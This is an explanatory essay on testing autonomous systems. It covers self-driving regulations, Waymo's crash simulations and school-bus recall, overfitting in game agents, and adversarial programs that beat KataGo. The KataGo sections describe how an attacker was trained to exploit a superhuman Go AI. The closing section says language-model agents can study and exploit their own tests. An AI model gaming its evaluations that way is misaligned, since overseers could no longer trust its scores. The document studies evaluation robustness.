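Engineers can describe two converging aircraft with a handful of variables, but a city street has pedestrians, parked vans, traffic lights and school buses, and nobody has a complete model of it from which to sample journeys. Regulators and developers of self-driving cars therefore combine hand-picked scenarios with simulated random traffic. Driverless taxis now cover millions of miles a week among ordinary road users, so regulators and developers can also check test results against real driving, which the air-combat teams cannot do.

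### Three motorway scenarios

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, sets the conditions for approving automated lane-keeping systems, which control a car's steering and speed on motorways. Its guidance describes three dangerous situations. In a cut-in, a slower car moves into the lane just ahead. In a cut-out, the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stationary one. In the third, the car ahead slows down sharply. The regulation calls this "car-following", but Alms et al. think "braking" would be clearer. Each situation is a template with numbers to fill in, such as the cars' speeds, the gap between them and how quickly the other car moves sideways.

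No driver could avoid every possible cut-in. The regulation therefore requires the system to avoid reasonably preventable collisions, and uses a simulation of a skilled and attentive human driver to determine which those are (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024, *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*).

For cut-ins there is also a formula. If the cars are closing at $v$ metres per second, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact, measured as the other car enters the lane, is more than

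$$\frac{v}{2 \times 6} + 0.35 \text{ seconds}$$

This is the time a car needs if it waits 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the car is travelling at 60 km/h and another cuts in at 40 km/h, the limit is 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 metres. According to the text on Lexploria, a legal database, the formula applies only if the other car keeps its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. In conditions the regulation doesn't specify, the system has to match a "competent and careful human driver".

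One version of that driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a danger, then 0.75 seconds to start braking and 0.6 seconds to reach full braking, at 0.774 g. In the same cut-in, this driver needs about 10 metres, measured from when the sideways movement becomes noticeable. A driver half a second slower would need almost 13 metres, so every cut-in between 10 and 13 metres would count as "unpreventable". The pass mark therefore depends heavily on the choice of driver.

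A second model in the regulation brakes gently before an emergency develops, which makes more collisions preventable. Neither model had been validated against people in real emergencies. In simulated replays of 38 real near-crashes caused by cut-ins, both reacted rather differently from the human drivers, and one generally braked later.

The system has to pass every preventable case, so nobody needs to weight the cases by how common they are. But this means claiming that the system never fails a preventable case, and testers can try only some of the combinations. UNECE, the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, publishes the regulation with one annex on the critical scenarios and another on track tests. The track tests are a minimum, and the testing authority can add its own.

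### From a list of tests to a safety case

Three templates are a reasonable start for a motorway, but a self-driving car in a city would need far more. On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted broader rules in UN Regulation No. 185 and a companion global technical regulation. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks vehicle rules, lists cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles among those the UN Regulation covers.

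The new rules require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) adds that each manufacturer needs a safety management system, which covers how the company finds and handles risks. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring and reporting after the vehicles are in use.

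This makes manufacturers responsible for much more of the scenario selection. They know their systems' weak points best, but they also gain most from easy tests, so a regulator has to examine how the company chose its scenarios as well as whether its system passed them. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules but said they should not count as definitive validation of the technology.

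### Replaying fatal crashes

City scenarios can be drawn from crash records rather than an expert's imagination. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, collected information on every fatal crash in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. It then excluded those its cars would not face, such as crashes outside its operating area (Waymo, 2021). Of the 72 crashes that remained, 20 involved a pedestrian or cyclist (Claims Journal, 2021).

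Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, worked out how the vehicles had moved before each crash, then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software. The software replaced either the initiator, whose unexpected move led to the crash, or the responder, who had to react to that move.

| Role of the software | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Outcome unchanged |
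|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Responder | 39 | 82% | 10% | 8% |

In all the unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the car from behind.

The perfect score as initiator is weak evidence that the software can handle emergencies, because it can avoid most crashes caused by speeding or running red lights just by obeying the rules. Obeying them is still a real safety benefit, since many people die in such crashes. The responder results are better evidence of how the software copes when somebody else makes a mistake.

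A test that uses only crashes involving human drivers also makes any new driver look safer than it is. Suppose drivers meet 100,000 similar emergencies and crash in 1% of them, purely by chance. The records will contain 1,000 crashes. If equally good drivers then face those 1,000 situations again, about ten will crash. A researcher using the crash records would find that the second group avoided 99% of the crashes, although it is no safer than the first. Some situations are hard for any driver, so real crashes aren't purely a matter of chance, and the bias in Chandler was probably smaller, though it still favours the software.

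Crash records also leave out the situations that people handle well and the software handles badly. Replaying fatal crashes can therefore show how many of them the software would have prevented, but not how many new ones it would cause. The aircraft engineers could measure this induced risk because they also simulated encounters that would otherwise have ended safely.

### An attentive driver for comparison

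Waymo reduced the first of these biases by putting a simulated human driver through the same reconstructed crashes. The simulated driver is unimpaired and always watching the danger, which is a higher standard than the average motorist. Waymo excluded crashes in which the car was hit from behind and compared how the software and the simulated driver performed when responding to another road user. The simulated driver avoided 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, while Waymo's software avoided 75% and reduced the risk by 93%.

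Those percentages come from a small set. Avoiding 10 and 12 crashes out of 16 would produce them exactly, and the software would then be ahead by only two crashes. If two equally good drivers differed on only two crashes, the same driver would do better in both half the time by luck.

The model driver also starts each emergency from the position and speed that Waymo's software had chosen. The test therefore compares only how well the two react, and it doesn't show whether a careful person would have been driving more slowly before the emergency.

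That omission matters in the case of a Waymo car that struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. Waymo said the car had braked to under 6 mph before impact, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The comparison supports the claim that the software reacted quickly, but it can't show whether the car's original speed was right for a street outside a school. Education Week (2026) reports that the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating how the cars are meant to behave in school zones, including whether they keep to speed limits.

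Crash records are only one source of Waymo's scenarios. By 2020 the company had developed more than 40,000 simulation scenarios at a closed test site, where staff had jumped out of portable toilets and thrown stacks of paper in front of the sensors, according to its safety report (Waymo, 2020). Waymo also based scenarios on what its cars encountered on the road. After they met crowds looking at holiday decorations in San Francisco, the company staged pedestrians breaking out of a group into the car's path, recorded the result and reproduced it in simulation (Waymo, 2022).

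A library this large can find many faults, but because people picked the scenarios, it can't show how often the car crashes.

### How many miles would be enough

The obvious way to measure a crash rate is to drive until there are enough crashes to count. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a self-driving fleet would have to drive to show that its death rate was no higher than that of American drivers, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure bound, the fleet would need about 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

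That calculation assumes no deaths at all. Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers, when it does have some fatal crashes, takes much longer. Let $\lambda_h$ be the human death rate per mile and $\lambda_c$ the fleet's rate. For 95% confidence, and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists, the distance needed is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,\lambda_c}{(\lambda_h - \lambda_c)^2}$$

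If the fleet is 20% safer, $\lambda_c$ is 0.87 deaths per 100 million miles and $n$ is about 11 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars roughly 500 years to drive. The difference between the two rates is squared in the denominator, so it takes far less time to show that a fleet is safer than people when the difference is large.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the zero-failure calculation. It had driven a little over 220 million by March, so it was adding about 4 million a week. Even at that rate, driving 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years.

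The miles were also driven by many versions of the software, each a different policy. At the current rate, a version that stays on the road for two months drives about 35 million miles, a distance over which average American drivers would cause fewer than one death. To judge whether a new version is safe before releasing it, developers therefore need a way to learn about rare crashes from much less driving.

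### Making dangerous situations common

Importance sampling, which tests dangerous situations more often than they occur, reduces the driving needed. If a situation $s$ has probability $p(s)$ in real traffic and $q(s)$ in the test, each run gets the weight $w = p(s)/q(s)$. The estimated crash rate over $n$ runs is

$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,c_i$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if run $i$ ended in a crash and 0 otherwise.

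Suppose the car ahead brakes violently on one trip in 10,000, and the self-driving car crashes in 2% of those trips and in no others. Its true crash rate is then two per million trips. A tester simulates 10,000 trips and makes the car ahead brake violently in half of them.

| Invented example | Ordinary trips | Violent-braking trips |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real trips | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| Share of test trips | 50% | 50% |
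| Weight of each test trip | about 2 | 0.0002 |
| Test trips | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Crashes observed | 0 | 100 |

The estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or two crashes per million trips, which is correct. Its standard error is about 10% of its value. Getting the same precision from random trips would require about 100 crashes, which would take 50 million trips, so the test is 5,000 times faster.

The gain depends on knowing which situations are dangerous. Suppose the car also has an unknown fault that causes a crash in one of every 100,000 ordinary trips. The true rate is now 12 crashes per million trips, but there is only a 5% chance that the fault will appear in the test's 5,000 ordinary trips. The tester will usually report two crashes per million, with a small error bar. If the fault does appear, the single crash has a weight of 2, and the estimate jumps to about 200 per million.

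A sensible tester would therefore keep many ordinary trips in the test and treat a crash in any of them as a warning that $q$ was badly chosen.

### Traffic trained to cause crashes

Real traffic is harder to reweight than a single braking car because a drive contains thousands of moments at which another driver could do something dangerous. If the test changes the odds at each moment, each run's final weight is the product of the weights from all those moments. If the weight doubles or halves at each of 20 moments, the final weights can range from about one millionth to one million. A few runs then dominate the estimate, which removes most of the speed-up.

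In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to make simulated traffic more dangerous at a few critical moments. At those moments, the network raises the chance that a simulated driver makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in close to the car being tested. The rest of the time, the simulated drivers behave like the people in recorded traffic. The importance weights change only at the critical moments, so they vary much less.

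Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles to train this network because very few moments in traffic bear on a crash, and the useful signal is lost among the uneventful ones. Feng and colleagues used a method they call dense reinforcement learning, which removes the uneventful moments from the training data and joins the critical ones together, so that the network learns only from situations in which its choice could matter. This training taught the network how to test a car without changing the car's own policy.

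The team then tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, surrounded by simulated vehicles that its software treated as real. They report that the method makes evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. At those rates, a test that would take 100 million miles in random traffic would take between 1,000 and 100,000 miles.

Feng and colleagues keep track of the weights, so they can also estimate a crash rate from the crashes their search finds, which the adaptive stress testing used for aircraft does not allow. The estimate is only as realistic as the model of ordinary traffic it uses, and the method speeds up the discovery of only those dangers that the trained traffic can create.

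### The road record

Waymo's driverless miles provide a check on this testing, and so far the crash rates are very low. Waymo's latest comparison with human drivers on similar roads covers five urban areas up to June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
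| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The 95% reduction corresponds to about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Allowing for chance in such a small count, and treating the human figure as exact, the reduction is between about 85% and 99%. The same miles provide much less evidence about deaths alone, because average American drivers would have caused only about three deaths in that distance.

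The size of the reduction depends partly on where the cars drive. Waymo had 65% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Los Angeles and 90% fewer in San Francisco. Waymo's rates in the two cities were fairly similar, at 0.86 and 0.67 per million miles, but the human rate was 2.49 in Los Angeles and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's overall reduction will therefore change as it moves into new cities, even if its driving stays the same.

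Waymo did the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and it lets other researchers download the data. It adjusted the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and excluded freeways. It also raised the human injury rate to allow for crashes that nobody reported to the police. That adjustment is uncertain, but without it the reduction would still be about 74%, compared with 82%. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) also object that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance, so the figures don't apply to driving elsewhere.

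The road data are partly consistent with the Chandler simulations, in which the software could not prevent some crashes where its car was hit from behind. On the road, front-to-rear injury crashes fell by only 48%, compared with 96% for those between vehicles at intersections. Front-to-rear crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. This category also includes cases where the Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead, so the match is suggestive but inexact.

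### Passing stopped school buses

In the same period, Waymo's cars repeatedly broke a basic American traffic rule by passing stopped school buses. Drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, and stay stopped until it finishes loading or unloading. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a bus, then drove around it while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month.

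Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, had cameras on its buses. In a letter to Waymo, it counted 19 illegal passes of school buses since the start of the school year, including one while a student was still in the road. Five happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that a software update was in place, although some of those cars may not have received it yet. The total had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

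Waymo recalled the software in December 2025. Its filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), covers 3,067 vehicles and explains the fault. The cars had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, when a car was waiting behind or beside a school bus, its software sometimes classified it as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

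The fault caused no collisions, so it did not affect Waymo's crash rates. An injury rate can fall by 82% while the software develops a dangerous behaviour in one kind of situation.

Austin's buses still record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, nearly all by human drivers. Comparing Waymo with those drivers would require knowing how often each met a stopped bus, a figure NHTSA has asked Waymo to provide. An Austin school official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that people tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning". All the cars share one policy, so ticketing one doesn't affect how any of them drive unless the company changes the software.

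### Had Waymo tested it?

Waymo had tested its cars around school buses years earlier. Its 2020 safety report lists "Detect and Respond to School Buses" among the abilities it tested, each with varied road layouts, speeds and lighting. Thinking of the situation is usually the hardest part of writing a scenario for a rare danger, and experts had already done that.

That does not show that Waymo tested the behaviour that failed. According to the company, the fault appeared only with the August 2025 release, so any pass in 2020 came from a different policy. The public documents do not show which school-bus scenarios Waymo ran on the new release, or how they ended. Many of the cars stopped but set off again too soon, so a test that ended when the car stopped would have recorded a success. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA demanded details of every relevant test and simulation,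 but Waymo's answer does not appear to be public.

Waymo's filing says the fix reached the cars after "successful validation" but doesn't describe the validation. In early December, Austin's school district lent the company a car park and seven buses of different makes. Waymo tested two cars there for four hours, and the district recorded two or three more violations afterwards.

One later failure had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This account is preliminary and comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A test of the car's software alone would have missed this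 mistake, because the system that drives on public roads includes its remote staff.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that, according to the regulator, most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished installing the update. That is strong evidence that the update did not end the violations. It doesn't show whether they became less frequent, because the cars had been on the road with the fault for only about two months before the update. Waymo, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), says that it has improved the cars' behaviour and has had no citations since March, but that period includes the summer holiday, when far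 fewer school buses run.

Random traffic and a search for crashes could both have missed this fault. The bus was behaving normally, and a program rewarded for causing collisions would have earned nothing for runs in which the car broke the law without crashing. A tester would have needed a scoring rule that penalised passing the bus and a run long enough for the car to stop waiting and pass it.

### Why regulators keep catalogues

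With a catalogue, every manufacturer's car has to handle the same cut-in. If scenarios were drawn at random for each company, one could face a harder set than another. Regulators could draw one set for everybody, but they would still need to explain to a company why a particular failure, perhaps in a situation no person could have survived, should keep its car off the road. Regulation 157 settles this in advance by defining which collisions are preventable.

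Repeatable tests help with approval as well as engineering. An authority in one country can rerun a test performed in another, and a manufacturer can show that it has fixed the exact failure the authority found. Common rules also spare companies from preparing for different tests in each country. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the June 2026 rules are meant to give manufacturers clarity and avoid fragmented national approaches.

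Zenzic (2022), a British organisation that promotes self-driving vehicles, chose cut-ins and cut-outs for a proposed safety rating partly because they are easy for consumers and lawmakers to understand. Another reason was that manufacturers already performed similar tests for regulators and for Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, so the extra work would be small.

Companies can also abuse a predictable test. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, recognised the standard emissions test and ran their full pollution controls only during it. A regulator can make this harder by publishing the scenario templates and the ranges of speeds and gaps, then drawing the exact values on the day of the test. Companies would still know what their cars must handle, but they could no longer tune them to one exact gap.

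The monitoring required under the 2026 rules could supply new templates as cars fail in unexpected ways. A template based on the Austin violations would include the remote assistant and run until the bus had folded in its stop arm.

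## Game-playing agents: new levels and hostile opponents

A computer can play thousands of game levels in an hour, whereas flights in an F-16 are scarce and a self-driving car can cover millions of miles between serious crashes. Researchers can therefore use games to measure how much an agent's score on familiar scenarios overstates its average on new ones, and to compare that average with its results against an opponent built to beat it.

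### Familiar and unfamiliar levels

CoinRun is a simple platform game that researchers at OpenAI wrote to test learned agents. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and the coin is the only reward. A program generates each level from one of about four billion numbers, called seeds.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained nine agents for 256 million time steps each, varying only the number of levels they could practise on. Eight had fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and the ninth got a new random level every time. The team then tested the agents on new levels, averaging each score over 10,000 attempts. Because the generator drew the practice and test levels from the same distribution, a gap between an agent's scores on them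 shows how far it had learned its own levels instead of the game. The team ran the experiment five times with fresh practice sets, using both a small neural network and a deeper one.

| Practice levels | Small network, practice levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, practice levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
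| 1,000 | 95.7% | 72.5% | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

After training on 100 levels, the deeper network failed on 0.6% of those levels and 33% of new ones.

A tester who ran only the practice levels would also have picked the wrong agent. Among the small networks, the one with 100 practice levels scored almost 9 points more on its own levels than the one with unlimited practice did, but 23 points less on new levels.

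For the deeper network, the gap fell below 2 points at 4,000 levels and below 1 point at 8,000. The small network still had a gap of 1.7 points at 16,000. The number of levels needed also depends on the game. For agents trained to find their way through random mazes, the gap was almost 12 points at 16,000 mazes and closed only at about 128,000.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. In almost all of them, agents strongly overfitted to small practice sets, and closing the gap between scores on practice levels and new ones took as many as 10,000 practice levels.

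These are the numbers of levels needed for training, but detecting the problem takes far fewer. A test on 100 new levels would have given the weakest CoinRun agents a score of about 67% with a standard error of 5 points, which is precise enough to detect a 33-point gap. Even a team with too few scenarios to train a good agent should therefore keep some of them out of training.

The new levels come from the same generator as the practice levels, so a high score on them doesn't show that the agent could handle levels of another kind. Cobbe and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the choice of generator for the practice levels strongly affected how well agents did on levels designed by people.

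### Memorised moves in Atari games

Before Procgen, researchers mostly tested game-playing agents on the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of games for the Atari 2600 console. In its original version, each game always started in the same state, and the same sequence of actions always produced the same result. An agent could therefore do well by finding one good sequence and repeating it.

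A program called the Brute does this. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) compared it with DQN, a well-known agent that uses a neural network. The Brute averaged 6,909 points on Asterix, against DQN's 3,501, but only 1,132 on Beam Rider, against DQN's 4,687. In an earlier evaluation, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

One remedy is to vary the start, but a random wait of 0 to 30 frames before the agent takes control allows only 31 starts, and a program could memorise a sequence for each. A better remedy is "sticky actions", where the game sometimes ignores the agent's choice and repeats its previous action. If this happens a quarter of the time, a memorised sequence with 20 changes of action would run as planned in only about 0.3% of attempts. The Brute failed when the researchers added sticky actions.

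Agents that respond to what is on the screen cope much better with sticky actions. *Dopamine* (2018), which presents software for training such agents, reports that sticky actions usually lowered the scores of DQN and a newer agent, Rainbow, but that Rainbow still scored higher than DQN.

Sticky actions stop an agent from replaying a fixed sequence, but it can still memorise what to do at every point of one level. Cobbe and colleagues cite maze experiments in which neither random starts nor sticky actions reliably prevented this. They then used Procgen to imitate the Atari set-up, giving agents the same levels in the same order every time. The agents became competent on the first several levels of most games, which gave "an illusion of meaningful progress". When the team put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

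### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Testing an agent on a random sample of levels gives a good estimate of its average performance, but random testing will rarely include the one opponent that the agent can't beat. The best-known example comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it.

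KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, and its users measure the amount of search in "visits". With 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played repeatedly against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply, but it had no access to the weights. It first played early, weak versions that did no search, then stronger ones as it started to win.

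The first adversary exploited the rules for ending a game. It led KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, while the adversary was ahead on points. To block this, the team forbade KataGo to pass when passing could still change the result, and trained a second adversary.

The second adversary won by capturing rings of stones. It first places a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a closed loop. The adversary then surrounds the loop from outside. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, KataGo has many chances to save its stones but does not detect the danger. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

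| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but ten million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end home computers. The figure in the last row comes from only 50 games, so the true value could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

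Amateurs easily beat the adversary at Go, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. A single rating for each player can't describe these results, because with such ratings, a player who beats a stronger opponent would be expected to usually beat a weaker one as well.

KataGo's project page rates its networks using about two million games, all between KataGo networks, and notes that this may slightly inflate the ratings. That many games make the ratings very precise, but they are unlikely to reveal a weakness that only a very different style of play exposes.

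### A mistake that ordinary games rarely punish

KataGo came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it as a practice partner. As far as Wang and colleagues know, they were the first to exploit these weaknesses.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested a reason in a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, a post about the attack. To judge whether a group is safe, a player has to count the empty points next to it. The network may do this by passing counts from each stone to its neighbours. If the group forms a ring, the counts could travel around it and be added again, making the group look safer than it is. Wu estimated that a simple method like this would work in more than 99.9% of cases, so self-play would do little to push the network toward a better one. He was more than 70% confident that this was roughly right.

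At least two other superhuman programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Because it loses to amateurs, it would normally be expected to win almost no games against either program.

People can use the attack much more effectively. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to play the strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the same strategy to beat several leading programs.

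### Defences against the last attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with a ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version using 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then gave the adversary about 50% more training, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network with 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to build a program that would also resist new attacks. They wanted it to avoid blunders that a human would avoid, to force attackers to use a lot of computation in training, and to overcome its weaknesses when given more time to search. They tested later versions of KataGo, which had been trained on more ring positions, and two defences of their own.

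In one of these, the program and its attacker took turns training for nine rounds. In the other, the team replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which combines information from small areas of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The team then trained new attackers against each program.

| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
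|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by the ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. For example, the newly trained attacker that won 81% of games when its opponent used 512 visits won only 4% when it used 4,096. But every defended program lost a large share of its games to at least one new attacker, usually through another version of the ring. The vision transformer failed too, so KataGo's type of network is unlikely to be the main cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that share its blind spots.

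A test against known attacks would have missed most of this and made the defence look successful. In the nine-round experiment, the program quickly learned to beat each attacker more than 95% of the time, and the final version beat all the earlier attackers.

Failing to find an attack can also mislead. The new attackers did rather badly after the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds, so those versions of the program looked robust. The ninth-round attacker then beat all three versions. The researchers concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training. A tester who reports finding no attack should therefore also report how much effort went into the search and how many times it was restarted.

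*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a more recent design that combines the two types of network. It cut an adversary program's success rate from 70% to 24% and also improved ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues describe the test as using ring positions from the original attack, so this result also doesn't show how the design would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

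Trying many attackers takes a lot of computing. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that uses less computing and needs no trained attacker. It searches directly for game situations that an agent handles badly.

### Two numbers for one agent

The average $J$ from the first section weights each opponent by how often the agent meets it. The worst case depends only on the opponent that does best against the agent:

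$$W(\pi) = \min_{o}\, w(\pi, o)$$

where $w(\pi, o)$ is the chance that policy $\pi$ beats opponent $o$. Suppose KataGo, at 4,096 visits, beats ordinary opponents 99.9% of the time. It beats the original ring adversary in 2.7% of games. The average then depends on how often it meets that adversary.

| Share of games against the adversary | KataGo's average win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.8% |
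| 1 in 100 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 90.2% |
| All | 2.7% |

KataGo's worst-case win rate is at most 2.7% in every row, and could be lower if a better attacker exists. Whether KataGo wins or loses almost every game therefore depends on who chooses the opponent.

The average also does little to reveal the weakness. If the adversary appeared once in 10,000 games, a random test of 10,000 games would contain about ten ordinary losses and one loss to the adversary, and nobody would have a reason to single that one out.

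Game theorists measure a strategy's worst case by its exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent can gain against it than against perfect play. A strategy with a better average result can be more exploitable, as in rock-paper-scissors. Count a win as 1 and a loss as −1, and suppose opponents choose scissors 80% of the time and rock and paper 10% each. Always playing rock earns 0.7 per game on average, while choosing at random earns 0. But an opponent who switches to always playing paper wins every game against the first strategy and averages 0 against the second. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns of the same problem in games with hidden information, where tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents that exploit those opponents' flaws.

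In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), agents for a digital card game were closely matched when they played each other but 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. Each exploitability figure came from a single training run, so some of that difference may be luck.

In small games, a solver can identify the best moves and so check an agent's play exactly. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) uses two such games, Connect Four and Chomp, to distinguish superhuman play from perfect play. An agent can have a high win rate and still pick losing moves in positions that its usual opponents never reach. Go has around $10^{172}$ possible positions, so no solver can check KataGo's play this way. A successful attack on KataGo shows that the program is at least that exploitable, but a failed attack sets no upper limit on how exploitable it is.

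### Will the contrived opponent ever appear?

Most KataGo users want to practise or analyse their games and have no reason to build strange rings, so average performance in normal play is the right measure for them. KataGo's developers kept the number of ring positions in its training small to protect its strength in normal games, which is a sensible choice for these users. The gift attack is even more contrived. It depends on a rule against repeating earlier positions, and a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the follow-up work, estimates that the exact version of this rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions.

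An agent that practises against rare attacks has less time to practise ordinary games. A perfect Go player wouldn't have to choose between them, because it would play well against every opponent.

Testers have much less reason to ignore contrived opponents when somebody gains by beating the agent. An enemy who discovers a weakness will use it as often as possible, so the mix of opponents depends on the agent's weaknesses. Testers of aircraft collision avoidance could reasonably discount very unlikely manoeuvres because other pilots are not trying to cause a collision, but an enemy fighter pilot might choose an unlikely manoeuvre because it works.

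Finding the weakness can also take much less computing than training the agent. Training the ring adversary took about 2,200 days of work by one graphics processor, or roughly three weeks on a hundred of them, which was 14% of the computing that went into KataGo. People could then copy the strategy without further computing, and it worked against every copy of the program. An attacker would need access to the agent or to something similar, so keeping an agent secret helps. But the wins against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo show that an attack can work against a program the attacker never practised against.

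Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who lost to the Go program AlphaGo in 2017, said in August 2026 that people could now beat the top programs by "playing dumb". According to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he said that making messy moves that the program follows until it loses can work even after giving it a nine-stone head start. This was a livestream remark, not a test of the latest networks, but it is consistent with Pelrine's earlier win.

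A month before, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had beaten KataGo by two games to one with cautious, conventional play. He had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds for each move. He also started with a two-stone advantage, but most observers had still expected him to lose, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

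## Language-model agents: when a fixed test is learned or exploited

KataGo lost because an opponent studied it and found a weakness. An agent built on a language model can study its own test in the same way. It can read files, run experiments and use its scores to work out how the test is graded, and a more capable agent does all of this better.

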